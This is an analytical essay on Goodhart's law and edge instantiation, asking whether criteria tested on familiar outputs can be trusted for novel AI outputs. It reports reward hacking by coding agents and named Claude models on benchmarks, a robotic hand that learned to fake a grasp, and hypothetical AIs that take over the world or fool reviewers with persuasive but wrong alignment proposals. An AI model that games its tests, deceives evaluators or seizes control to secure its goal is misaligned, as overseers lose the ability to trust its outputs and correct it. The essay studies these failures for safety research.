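Weaker selection produces a milder version of this. Suppose the generator proposes all feasible designs equally often, and the engineers accept any design with a strength of at least $t$. On a graph, the feasible designs form a triangle, and the accepted ones form a smaller triangle of the same shape. The average durability of the accepted designs is a third of the smaller triangle's height, or $(100 - t)/3$. Suppose the town actually needs a strength of 60 and a durability of 20.

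| Minimum strength | Share of designs that pass | Average durability of those that pass | Share of passing designs that the town wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 33 | 4% |
| 60 | 16% | 13 | 25% |
| 70 | 9% | 10 | 11% |
| 90 | 1% | 3 | 0% |
| Highest possible | One design | 0 | 0% |

The load test is useful here because a pass mark of 60 raises the share of designs the town wants from one in 25, with no test, to one in four. But that mark also reduces average durability from 33 to 13, and a higher one would further reduce the durability the town needs, in exchange for unnecessary strength. If the engineers keep the strongest of ten thousand designs, its strength will typically be about 99, and its durability will average less than half a unit.

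In this example, the correlation between strength and durability holds across the whole range. Average durability is $(100 - s)/2$ at every strength $s$, so engineers who had measured the durability of a few dozen ordinary designs would have seen the trade-off. Edge instantiation is therefore a claim about where the best scores lie, which is different from extremal Goodhart's claim about whether the score still tracks the goal there. A correlation can also break for reasons unrelated to the optimum, as when a new material makes the load test equally misleading for a middling lattice and the best one.

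In practice, the two probably often occur together. Suppose that engineers have always split their budgets about evenly between strength and durability, so that richer towns get bridges that are both stronger and longer-lasting. Across the old bridges, strength predicts durability very well, and the load test looks like a good test of both. But the correlation comes from the engineers' habits, and a program that maximises strength need not follow them. It chooses $s = 100$ and $d = 0$, where strength no longer predicts durability. This gives a reason why a search would end up in the region where the measure fails, which the general argument for extremal Goodhart lacked.

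Yudkowsky describes a similar change in an agent whose goal is to produce smiles. While the agent is weak, it may be able to produce them only by making people happy, so everyone watching concludes that the goal is a good one. As it becomes more capable, it gains ways to produce smiles that don't involve people at all.

Russell's word "often" matters because maximising a criterion doesn't always make the unmeasured variables worse. The colour of a bridge's paint doesn't compete with strength, so maximising strength leaves the colour wherever the generator happens to put it. If thicker girders make the bridge both stronger and more durable, a search for strength will also improve durability. To apply Russell's observation to a real criterion, one has to know which unmeasured variables compete with it, and that may be hard to find out for a new kind of design.

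### Why asking for "enough" is not a full escape

An apparently easy fix, which *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* raises as an objection to Russell, is to ask for enough of something instead of as much as possible. An AI that builds widgets could make 15 by working efficiently, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry, or $10^{60}$ by taking over the world and optimising the universe for widgets. If its goal is to make as many as possible, the last option is best, but if its goal is to make 15, it can apparently just work efficiently.

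The difficulty is that the world is uncertain. Let $v$ be the number of widgets, and let the AI's reward be $-(v-15)^2$, which is highest when $v$ is exactly 15. The expected reward of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$-\operatorname{Var}(v \mid \pi) - \big(\mathbb{E}[v \mid \pi] - 15\big)^2.$$

If an ordinary factory makes 15 widgets on average, the second term is zero. But late deliveries and broken machines still cause variation, and the AI gains by reducing it. If output in the ordinary factory has a standard deviation of 2, its expected reward is −4. A factory with large reserves and complete control over its suppliers might get the standard deviation down to 0.1, for an expected reward of −0.01. Both factories make a normal number of widgets, but the variance in the second is extremely low, and an AI that keeps reducing it eventually removes any people who might interfere. The result doesn't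 depend on the square, since any reward that peaks at 15 penalises spread around the peak.

Yudkowsky makes the same point about pass/fail goals with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which an agent told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop. This is easy to explain if the score rises with the amount of water, but it can also happen if the score is 1 when the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. An agent that has poured in four buckets might be 99.9% sure of success. It could raise this to 99.99% by building copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron, in case one of them breaks down or somebody takes water out. An agent that maximises its probability of success will therefore prefer to flood the workshop, even though its score can't go above 1.

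A gain of 0.09 percentage points decides the agent's choice only because the score has no penalty for a wet floor. If each extra helper lowered the score by 0.001 points, the agent would stop at four buckets, but somebody would have had to think of helpers first. Yudkowsky expects such patches to move the problem without removing it. Ruling out one extreme solution usually leaves a neighbouring extreme as the new maximum. For example, an agent forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms of material can build a small helper within the limit, and that helper can build others that flood the workshop.

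The cauldron example applies to agents that plan under uncertainty. It's less of a problem for people who apply a pass mark to a finished product. Once a bridge has passed its load test, nobody can make that result more certain. The remaining question is how the search chose among the designs that could pass.

Yudkowsky answers that a ranking at any stage of the search can be enough to cause edge instantiation. An agent that doesn't maximise might accept any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success. This rule allows the agent to flood the workshop or to pour in four buckets and stop. If the part of the agent that suggests plans ranks them by, say, how little disk space it uses, the flood might come first, and nothing in the later stages would rule it out. The agent might also satisfy the rule by building a second agent that does maximise.

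In the bridge example, even a little ranking is enough to cause this. When the engineers accept random designs with a strength of at least 60, average durability is 13. If the program instead lists its designs from cheapest to most expensive and the engineers take the first one that passes, they get a strength of exactly 60 and a durability of 0. Nobody maximised strength, and the pass mark was moderate, but durability is as low as it would have been under full maximisation. A coding system that returns the shortest program that passes a set of tests has the same structure. Not every ranking is harmful. If the program listed designs by how closely they resembled existing bridges, the engineers would get something safe and familiar but lose most of the novelty.

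Yudkowsky sees a few possible ways to avoid this problem. Engineers could build agents whose goals cover everything people care about. They could build limited optimisers, which predictably find only solutions that people consider normal. (A quantilizer, which picks at random from the better outputs instead of taking the best, is an attempt at this.) Or they could build agents that avoid large effects on the world, although this wouldn't cover every case, because a solution can meet a request in a bizarre way without having large effects, as a bridge that rusts early would.

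Yudkowsky hypothesizes that edge instantiation resists patches, and supports this with examples of patches that fail. He doesn't claim that the problem is unsolvable. The examples are convincing about the patches they cover, and they show why a pass mark alone guarantees nothing. They don't establish how often a real search on a real generator ends at an extreme solution that people would object to.

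### The dispute over faces

Much of the later argument has been about whether edge instantiation applies to systems that learn from data. Yudkowsky had argued earlier that human value is fragile because leaving out one component could ruin the result. A future designed without regard for boredom, for instance, might consist of one excellent moment repeated forever. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) replied in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that one could call human faces fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face.

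But image models don't leave out noses. Grace showed eight computer-generated faces, chosen without cherry-picking, and all of them looked like ordinary people, though Grace did once see a generated face made of neon green goo. People leave things out when they work from memory, as when a child draws a face without a nose or someone writes down human values and forgets boredom. A system that learns from a lot of data makes much smaller errors, and removing a component entirely is a poor test of whether small errors matter. If an AI learned Grace's values as well as image models have learned faces, Grace finds it plausible that it would carry them out better than Grace does.

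Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, granted that an AI can work out what a face is. But he said that if people asked it for the most face-like image possible, the result would not look very human.

Others thought this reply rested on a misunderstanding of how image generators work. In the kind that made Grace's faces, a generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real photographs. One critic took "the most face-like image" to mean the one at the point of highest probability, set the generator's random inputs to zero, their most probable value, and got a normal face. Another participant correctly noted that the most probable input need not produce the most probable image. Searching instead for the image that gets the highest score from the discriminator might produce something horrifying,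 but people don't normally use these models that way.

Soares's defenders answered that the search for the highest score is the relevant case. Someone who wants a really good essay wants the one that does best on some measure of quality, not the most probable one, which would be a single word or, after a correction for length, the same word repeated. Likewise, an AI that is supposed to bring about good outcomes needs a measure of goodness that remains accurate for the outcomes it selects. Learning such a measure is much harder than learning to produce typical examples.

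The critics reasonably replied that maximising a quality score alone doesn't produce good essays either, just as DeepDream, an early program that altered images to increase a classifier's response, didn't produce good pictures. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, can combine a model of realistic images with a score that steers towards the ones people asked for. A similar system for essays would sample ones that are both realistic and good. On this view, the model and the score both matter, and a search that uses only the score is badly designed.

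One defender accepted that this works for faces, but argued that it does so by trading quality for typicality. Faces are typical of the model's training images, so the trade loses little quality. The defender predicted that if engineers trained a diffusion model on every kind of image except faces, then used a classifier to steer it towards faces, they would struggle to get any that weren't nightmarish. This is only a prediction, but the experiment seems to be the right test for new kinds of output. Staying close to the training data keeps the search away from strange extremes, but also from the new plans and designs that the optimistic argument is about.

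Part of the disagreement comes from the word "small". Let $V$ be the goal and $U$ the learned score, and suppose that they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every possible output. If $\hat{x}$ has the highest score and $x^*$ is truly the best output, then

$$V(\hat{x}) \ge U(\hat{x}) - \varepsilon \ge U(x^*) - \varepsilon \ge V(x^*) - 2\varepsilon.$$

So an error that is small everywhere is harmless, even under the most extreme search, and Grace is right that imperfection alone doesn't imply disaster. But good performance on ordinary examples shows only that the error is small on those examples. An image model that produces one goo face in a million is excellent, but if that face has the highest score, a search for the highest score will return it every time.

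Pictures of faces are also unusually easy to check, because people can tell at a glance whether a picture looks like a face, and that is all anyone wants from it. A plan can look good without being good. If its faults are hidden, people might approve it by mistake and train a model to reproduce their mistaken approval very accurately.

### Do agents maximise their own concepts?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner objected to a different part of Soares's reply, which seems to require an agent that looks for whatever most strongly activates its own concepts. Turner doubts that agents work like this. People value friendship, but they don't look for the entity that would most strongly activate whatever part of the brain recognises potential friends.

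In Turner's account, a value is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. A person who values candy notices it in shops, thinks of it when hungry, and makes plans to get more. The person would still value candy if many of these tendencies were altered or removed. Similarly, if one student cares slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, both will probably do well in school. These values don't have to work sensibly in every conceivable situation, because nobody is searching through all of them for one where the values fail.

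Turner illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her child to work hard. Suppose she could make the child care either about working hard or about doing things she would evaluate as working hard. Unlike a child who cares about the work, a child who cares only about her evaluation has a reason to look for anything that would deceive her. Similarly, suppose an AI wanted diamonds and could predict where its own thinking would lead. It would avoid lines of thought likely to trick it into false beliefs about diamonds, because those beliefs would lead to fewer diamonds.

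Critics replied that this hides the conflict, because the agent itself decides which ideas count as tricks and may see a clever solution where its programmers would see a trick. Turner also points out that real agents compare a few plans, not all possible ones. That's true, but those few can still be extreme if the process that suggested them had already searched hard.

The essay example is a more direct answer. If someone has a model write a thousand essays and keeps the one with the highest quality score, the whole procedure maximises that score to some degree. The model's values can affect which essays it writes, but not the rule for picking the winner. So even if Turner is right about how an agent chooses, edge instantiation can still occur when people choose from its work.

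Turner strongly agrees about this case. In a setup where one system proposes plans to get high marks from another, Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against a proposer of that level of intelligence. Turner advises giving up on any scheme that requires people to evaluate every plan an AI might come up with. Turner allows an exception when people list the few plans they would accept, since there is then nothing to fool, but says this protection disappears when they try to verify good outcomes they couldn't have brought about themselves. Turner's argument therefore offers some hope that an AI with roughly the right values would act well, but no hope that people can rely on a familiar criterion while an AI searches for new ways to meet it.

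### Which uses fit which side

Grace's side of the argument fits cases where people take a model's output more or less as it comes. Someone who asks for a portrait, a summary or a routine piece of code usually wants something typical of good work, and a model that has learned what good work looks like can supply it. Even these outputs often reflect some search, because the model was earlier trained against a reward model, though a penalty on KL divergence limits how far that training can push them towards an edge. Turner's account may fit an assistant that considers two or three ways of arranging a trip and picks a sensible one, provided nothing has already selected those plans for their scores.

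Soares's argument fits cases where people keep whatever scores highest, such as long training against a fixed reward model, or a system that generates thousands of candidate programs and breeds new ones from the best. Grace's argument fits the town's engineers when they ask their program for one bridge, but Soares's fits them better as they rank more designs by how little each one sags.

No sharp line separates these uses. One of Soares's critics mentioned that planning systems built on diffusion models have a setting for how strongly the score steers the result. Raising it shifts the output from ordinary plans with lower scores to increasingly unrealistic plans with higher scores.

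## The objection premise by premise

Extremal Goodhart and edge instantiation each supply part of the objection to judging new outputs by familiar criteria. Assembled, it runs like this:

1. The success criterion leaves out part of the intent.
2. Some outputs therefore pass without meeting the intent.
3. Search keeps outputs that pass, whatever the reason they pass.
4. People tested the criterion on outputs that people produced, not on outputs like these.
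5. So a pass says less about intent than it used to.

The conclusion could mean that fewer of the passing outputs meet the intent, or only that nobody knows how many do anymore. The premises directly support only the second, weaker reading. Engineers never tried the load test on lattices, but that doesn't make it a worse test for lattices, and by luck it could be a better one. Supporting the first reading would require knowing how often the generator proposes each kind of passing output, and most of the disagreement is about that.

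### What the criterion leaves out

Wentworth defended the premise that criteria are incomplete against the reply that a chair is easy to check. Any product has some desirable properties that are easy to verify, such as a chair's backrest and lack of sharp edges, and a buyer can usually get someone else to supply those. But according to Wentworth, the easily checked properties typically don't include all the ones that matter, and Wentworth thinks the same holds for plans and research produced by AI.

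One critic answered that a chair's central property, that people can sit on it, is easy to check, and that the world would be more dangerous if such properties were hard to check. The critic accepts the premise but disputes its importance. Many omissions are harmless. For example, the load test doesn't check a bridge for arsenic, but this is harmless because the program never proposes bridges with arsenic in them. An omission does harm only if the generator's designs differ in the omitted property.

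In some fields the criterion may omit nothing. Wentworth argues that checking is easy in mathematics, and in much of physics and computer science, because people in those fields have found exact formulations of the concepts they care about. Checking is not easy in the areas of physics that lack such formulations. Christiano replied that recognising a good formulation is also much easier than inventing one.

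That may be true, but learning to recognise one can still take most of the effort. Another participant gave the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort that cryptographers had already spent learning what makes a cipher good, largely by discovering attacks. Even now, nobody can prove that AES is secure.

Some evidence suggests that incomplete criteria lead to failures in practice. *EvilGenie* (2025) is a benchmark for *reward hacking*, which means satisfying the measured objective in a way its designers didn't intend. Coding agents did this far more often on ambiguous problems, where the task leaves more of the intent unstated. *SpecBench* (2026) found that reward hacking also increased with the size of the program that agents had to write. It attributes this to the connections between features, which multiply much faster than the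 tests, while the tests mostly check one feature at a time. So a criterion that covers nearly all of the intent for a small output may cover much less of it for a large one. More capable models showed less reward hacking on this benchmark, but still some.

### How many passing outputs are intended

If a criterion is incomplete, some outputs almost certainly pass it without doing what was intended. In one case, engineers used human feedback to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp a ball, and the hand learned to look as if it were grasping the ball. But such outputs do little harm if the generator hardly ever proposes them.

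Suppose that on each try the generator proposes an output that passes and meets the intent with probability $a$, and an unintended pass with probability $b$. Everything else fails. If the engineers take the first output that passes, the probability that it meets the intent is the intended share,

$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Suppose the town wants a footbridge over a stream, with $a = 20\%$ and $b = 1\%$. The intended share is 20/21, or 95%, and the engineers need about five tries on average to find a passing design. If the town then asks for a bridge over a wide gorge, with $a = 0.01\%$ and $b = 0.1\%$, the intended share falls to 0.01/0.11, or 9%, so on average ten of every eleven passing designs aren't bridges the town wants. The engineers also need about 900 tries on average to find a passing design.

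If the load test never rejects a good design, it rejects 98.75% of the bad footbridges and 99.9% of the bad gorge bridges, so it did not become more lenient. The share of passing designs that are good fell because good designs became two thousand times rarer, while bad designs that passed became only ten times rarer. Doctors face the same problem when they screen for a rare disease, where most positive results are false even if the test is accurate.

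Allowing more tries makes no difference to the share. The probability of ending up with an intended output within $n$ tries is

$$\frac{a}{a+b}\Big(1-(1-a-b)^n\Big),$$

where the part in the large brackets is the probability that anything passes at all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a more general version that covers several generators at once. A longer search makes it more likely that the engineers find a passing design, but has no effect on whether that design is a good one.

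Search does keep outputs regardless of why they pass, but the best reply to this premise is that search therefore doesn't favor outputs that pass in unintended ways over those that pass as intended. It leaves the two kinds in the same proportion as the generator produced them.

A long search is nevertheless a reason to doubt the output it finds. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had language models write short programs until one passed a set of tests, then checked that program with a larger, hidden set. The proportion of wrong programs among those that passed rose with the number of tries, even though each try was independent of the ones before it. It rose because the models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, and on the hard tasks that remained, a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

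The same thing happens to the town if half its commissions are like the footbridge, half are like the gorge bridge, and the engineers can't tell which is which. They can then learn a lot from the number of failures before the first pass.

| Try on which the first design passes | Probability that it meets the intent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 20 | 68% |
| 30 | 24% |
| 40 | 11% |

If a bad bridge costs the town four times what it gains from a good one, the town should build only when the design has at least an 80% chance of being good. The engineers should therefore give up after sixteen tries, even if further tries are free. Stroebl and colleagues did the equivalent calculation for four real models at the same ratio of cost to benefit, and found that the best limit for each was five tries or fewer.

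All of this assumes a fixed generator and a pass/fail criterion. If the engineers instead keep the design with the highest score, a longer search can change the proportions. Training can too. If the engineers trained their program on the gorge designs that passed, they would give it ten unintended examples for every intended one, and exploiting the load test may be easier to learn than sound engineering.

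### Whether harder tasks have a lower share

The gorge figures are invented, so real generators may not behave this way. Intended solutions nearly always get rarer as tasks get harder, but it is an open question whether unintended passes get rarer as quickly.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) comes close to isolating this. Each task has a standard version and a hard one, and both contain the same exploits. The hard version only requires more honest work, with successful honest solutions taking a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never used an exploit on the standard versions, but used them at rates of 1.8% and 1.2% on the hard ones. The increase was larger for models that already exploited the standard versions. If this is typical, $b$ can rise as tasks get harder, because a model that can't find an honest solution tries another way to pass.

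*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found a similar pattern in three puzzles, including Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi. It tested five models at five levels of difficulty, which it raised by changes such as allowing fewer guesses or adding disks to the tower. For most combinations of model and puzzle, cheating became more common with each increase in difficulty. Each combination had only ten games per level, so the individual cheating rates are rough estimates.

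*Countdown-Code* (2026) provides evidence in the other direction. It measured the proportion of cheating among programs that passed the visible tests, which is close to one minus the intended share. Its models had learned to cheat during training, and the proportion was lower on a harder set of programming problems than on an easier one, probably because the hacks were also harder to carry out there. The worst model cheated in 14% of its passing programs on the harder set. So difficulty lowers the intended share when honest work gets harder and exploits stay easy, but it doesn't necessarily do so when both get harder.

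An optimist can add that generators improve. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong programs passed the tests more often, with the rate rising from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that a passing program from a stronger model was less likely to be wrong. Both findings can be true because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 97% of its passing programs are correct. The figure is 88% for a weak model that is right 10% of the time and has 1.5% of its wrong programs pass.

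On a given task, a better generator usually makes a pass more trustworthy, which is the opposite of the objection's conclusion. But people tend to use better generators for harder tasks. *EvilGenie* found less reward hacking in models that solved more problems, but notes that the hacking may have moved to problems harder than those in its benchmark.

### The exchange over alignment proposals

The most direct debate about these rates concerns alignment research. Leike's plan in 2022 was to build an AI system that could make more progress on alignment than its makers, rather than to solve alignment once and for all. People would then judge the system's proposals, and *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* argues that evaluation is easier than generation in this field too. Wentworth objected that selecting for proposals that look promising to a reviewer also selects for proposals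 that fool the reviewer.

One reply was that if people can't evaluate alignment proposals, they are in trouble with or without AI, because whoever found a good proposal could not convince anyone else to use it. But reviewers might be reliable when judging proposals from people trying to solve the problem, and unreliable when judging those from a slightly superhuman system trying to get the highest score. Human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but probably nobody selected them for looking sound while being unsound.

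Another participant illustrated the worry with made-up numbers. There are $2^{10000}$ strings of 10,000 bits. Perhaps $2^{1000}$ of them are coherent English, $2^{200}$ are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and $2^{100}$ are correct proposals. A system that picked a promising-looking proposal at random would be right about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. Each bit of selection halves the candidates, so to do better the system would need 100 bits of selection towards truth, which selecting harder for appearance can't provide.

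Someone asked whether so many proposals would survive a week's study by a top researcher such as Christiano. The participant guessed that $2^{300}$ proposals might pass the brief check used in training, $2^{250}$ a day of Christiano's attention, $2^{200}$ a month and $2^{150}$ five years. On these figures, about $10^{15}$ persuasive proposals would remain for each correct one even after five years.

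Wentworth argued more generally that, among all possible ten-page documents, those that look good vastly outnumber those that both look good and are good. Being good is an additional complicated constraint, and in a space with many dimensions such a constraint shrinks the number of candidates exponentially.

Christiano replied that the argument applies equally to human authors. If it worked, nearly everything people write to look like good alignment work would be persuasive but bad, which Christiano thought was only partly true. An argument whose conclusion is the same however smart the author is probably leaves out what matters. Christiano suggested thinking instead about delegating the work to sociopathic humans. If the evaluation is short, fooling the evaluator is obviously easier than doing good work. But if it is long, and equally well-informed critics are looking for flaws, Christiano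 expected doing good work to become easier quite quickly, depending on the kind of work.

Wentworth answered that people who write their own proposals can observe how they arrived at them, so they can trust the reasoning as well as the result. Authors who explain their thinking well can pass some of this trust on to readers, because a person finds it harder to fake a train of thought than a conclusion. An AI system's thinking is more likely to differ from ours, and it might find it easier to fake reasoning that humans can follow than to actually reason that way.

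The counting argument compares numbers of possible documents, but in the formula for the intended share, $a$ and $b$ are the rates at which a particular generator proposes them. The two comparisons agree only if the generator proposes every document equally often, which no author does. So Christiano is right that counting can't settle the matter. But the comparison with human authors also shows that people can get by with imperfect reviewing now because human researchers who want to solve the problem propose relatively few things that are persuasive and wrong. That may not be true of a system that engineers have trained to impress reviewers.

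Christiano took Wentworth to be claiming that evaluation is no easier than generation until the evaluator is nearly perfect. Christiano thought this was obviously wrong, and Wentworth agreed that this claim was the crux of their disagreement.

Each position is right for some values of $a$ and $b$. If better but still imperfect testing cut the unintended passes for the gorge bridge by a factor of a hundred, the intended share would rise from 9% to 91%. If there are $2^{100}$ persuasive proposals for every correct one, and the generator draws on them evenly, the same improvement would make no noticeable difference. The disagreement is therefore about the ratio of unintended to intended passes for a real system, which nobody in the exchange had measured.

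Leike was less confident than the slogan about evaluation suggests. He thought it unlikely that people could reliably avoid accepting bad proposals, though he wasn't certain they would fail with the first useful systems. He relied more on AI assistance to help people find flaws they would miss alone. He also observed that rejecting good proposals matters much less than accepting bad ones, since more computing can make up for the good ones lost. In the gorge example, a stricter test that halved $a$ but cut $b$ tenfold would raise the share from 9% to 33%, but the first pass would take about 6,700 tries instead of 900.

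AI assistance helps less when the assistants make the same mistakes, because a second reviewer won't catch a wrong answer that both find convincing. In data that Iyengar analysed, at least six of eight AI judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems. Taking a majority vote of nine judge calls instead of a single call increased the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53%. On a set of difficult science questions, the same vote reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

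Another participant suggested avoiding the search. If engineers train a system to imitate current alignment research, without rewarding it for favourable reviews, its proposals should be about as trustworthy as the ones people write now. This removes most of the pressure that Wentworth worried about, but, as usual with imitation, the proposals would be less novel. The later essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* says that safe automation has a real chance of success, though it could plausibly fail at several points. It recommends automating part of the field first and using the results to help automate the rest, which it calls conceptual alignment research.

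### A record built on other outputs

The premise about testing is true by default for any new kind of output. It doesn't matter for a proof checker, which needs no record of past successes, but it does for reviewers who have only read human proposals, because they need one. There is some direct evidence on how well their judgement carries over to AI proposals.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned research ideas, some from human experts and some from a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas beforehand and the finished projects afterwards. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more on every measure. Effectiveness scores fell from 6.00 to 4.13 for the 24 AI ideas, but only from 4.83 to 4.78 for the 19 human ones, according to figures from the study collected in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). On average, reviewers had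 overrated the AI ideas and scored the human ideas about right.

The objection predicts this result, but the study can't separate the effect of AI authorship from the effect of selection, because the AI ideas came from a search in which the system generated 4,000 initial ideas per topic and ranked the distinct ones in a tournament. The after-the-fact difference in effectiveness was also not statistically significant, so the result is stronger evidence that the AI ideas were overrated than that they were bad.

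An experiment with automatic checks suggests that difficulty matters more than novelty. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) tested signals that predict whether a language model's step-by-step solution is correct. One is the model's confidence, based on the probabilities it gave to the words it wrote. Another is a *probe*, a simple statistical model that takes the network's internal state as input. A threshold turns either signal into a pass/fail criterion. Balaji set thresholds on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with known answers, then applied them unchanged to other kinds of question, in 72 combinations of model, signal and question set.

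The error rate among accepted answers exceeded its target in 40 of the 45 combinations where the new questions were harder than the target allowed for, and in none of the 27 where they were easier. Unfamiliarity alone was therefore not enough to push the error rate over the target. But in both cases the criterion no longer lowered the error rate much. In the median combination, the error rate among accepted answers was 94% of what it would have been if Balaji had accepted everything. The easier questions stayed within the target mainly because the models got most of them right.

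### Checking the criterion on selected outputs

The most practical answer to the premise about testing is to make it false by testing the search's own designs rather than relying on old girder bridges. The engineers can run the search, sample the designs it selects, and find out by some independent means which are good. If 19 in 20 are good, they can trust the next design from the same search about that much. They don't need to know why the criterion works on these designs, or whether the designs lie inside the old tested region, because the sample comes from the same process as the designs the town will use.

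Balaji tried this alongside the more usual method of testing on ordinary outputs. Two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-4B, wrote 32 usable solutions to each of a set of new GSM8K problems (149 problems for one model and 243 for the other). For each signal, Balaji kept the highest-scoring of $n$ solutions, with $n$ from 1 to 32. Even keeping the best of 32 is fairly mild selection, at most 2.5 nats of KL divergence.

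In the usual method, Balaji set the threshold on unselected solutions to half of the problems and applied it to the selected solutions to the other half, repeating this for 1,000 random splits. The threshold was meant to keep the error rate among accepted solutions below the model's normal error rate, which was 16% for Qwen3.5-4B and 10% for Qwen3-4B. The table gives the actual error rate as a multiple of that target.

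| Model and signal | No selection | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.87 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, confidence | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 0.70 | 0.69 |

For the probe on Qwen3-4B, about 9% of accepted solutions were wrong without selection and about 15% with it. The probe on Qwen3.5-4B remained reliable under selection, and it was the only one of the four pairs in which choosing by the signal kept improving accuracy as the search grew. These figures are rough because they come only from the 3% to 14% of splits in which the method found an acceptable threshold, but they show that even a mild search can make a criterion's earlier record misleading.

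The formal guarantee did not indicate this. Under the guarantee, the method sets a threshold with too high an error rate in at most 10% of all cases, including those where it sets no threshold. A method that sets a threshold only 5% of the time can therefore meet the guarantee even if every threshold it sets has too high an error rate. In one of Balaji's simulations, which involved no selection, the method set a threshold in 0.4% of cases, and 69% of those thresholds had error rates above the target.

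Balaji then set the thresholds on solutions that had gone through the same best-of-$n$ selection, which restored the guarantee at every $n$. But with the best of 32, the method accepted an average of 0.5% of solutions or fewer for three of the four pairs. The exception was the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, where the accepted proportion rose from 9% to 22% because selection had brought the model's error rate down to 12%, below its target. So recalibration stopped people from trusting a criterion too much, but in most cases it left them with almost nothing to accept.

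Recalibration can do more when the criterion is a score. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored wrong answers from two Llama models. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 passed a larger share of the stronger model's wrong answers than of the weaker model's. Once Iyengar adjusted the pass mark so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, only 9 did, which is what chance would produce. The reward models had been scoring all of the stronger model's answers higher, right or wrong. A pass/fail test has no mark to adjust, so if the engineers discover that only 9% of the passing gorge designs are good, they know not to build the next one, but they still need a better test or a better generator.

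Recalibration depends on *ground truth*, a way to find out whether an output met the intent without relying on the criterion. GSM8K's answer key provides this. For a bridge that should stand for eighty years, engineers might use wind tunnels and accelerated corrosion, but those tests are also criteria, with their own untested regions. For an alignment proposal, people may learn the ground truth only after someone has used the proposal on a powerful system. Recalibration is most useful between these extremes, when establishing the truth for every output would take too much work but doing so for a sample is feasible.

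The sample can't be very small either. To be 90% confident that fewer than 10% of selected designs are bad, the engineers need to check 22 in a row without finding a bad one. To be equally confident that fewer than 1% are bad, they need to check 230. At the gorge bridge's rates, collecting even 22 passing designs would take about 20,000 tries. With an intended share of 9%, the engineers would almost certainly find a bad design among the first few they checked.

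The search also has to stay the same. The sample covers designs from one generator, chosen in one way by one criterion, on tasks of a certain difficulty. Iyengar concludes that people should measure a verifier again whenever the generator changes. This is awkward for anyone using the results to improve the system. If the engineers find that many of the selected lattices fail in high wind and retrain the program to avoid this, the next lattices come from a new generator, and the engineers have to start checking again.

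## How strong the objection is when the search is moderate

The most alarming results in the theory concern limits, such as the single highest score or a pass mark that rises without limit. Most real searches stop long before that. Keeping the best of a hundred answers from a language model is fairly mild selection, and the objection may be weak in such cases. That depends on how much a search of that size can change the output.

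### How far best-of-n can move outputs

Call an output an *exploit* if it scores highly without meeting the intent, and suppose the generator proposes one with probability $p$ on each draw. Best-of-n can return an exploit only if at least one of the n draws is an exploit, which happens with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n \le np.$$

The same reasoning applies to any other kind of output, so best-of-n makes each kind at most n times as likely as before. This is true however bad the score is, because even if the score ranks exploits above everything else, best-of-n can only select an exploit that the generator proposed.

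| How often the generator proposes an exploit | In the pool at 10 draws | At 100 draws | At 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Once in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| Once in 100 | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |

Researchers more often measure selection by KL divergence, and there is a simple formula for best-of-n. Rank all the outputs the generator might propose by score, and let $u$ be the fraction that the winner beats. For a single random draw, $u$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For the best of n, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, and the KL divergence between the two distributions is

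$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This comes to 3.6 nats at n = 100 and 8.2 at n = 10,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper limit, though many earlier papers had treated it as exact. For example, if a generator has just two outputs and proposes each half the time, selection can move it by at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that the pool rarely contains duplicates, as is usually true of long answers.

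The factor of n also limits good outputs. If the program proposes a brilliant gorge bridge once in a million designs, the best of a hundred will be that bridge at most once in 10,000 searches. So a search too small to find very rare exploits is also too small to find very rare good ideas. This matters for the optimistic argument, which was about outputs of a kind nobody had seen. A moderate search can still produce such outputs, but only if the program already proposes them fairly often.

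### The quantilizer bound

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed the quantilizer to have a similar guarantee. In an example from the abstract quoted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an agent trying to win money on the stock market accidentally causes a crash because its goal doesn't count a crash as bad. A quantilizer starts from a distribution $P$ of actions that people trust, such as the trades human traders make, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ by score.

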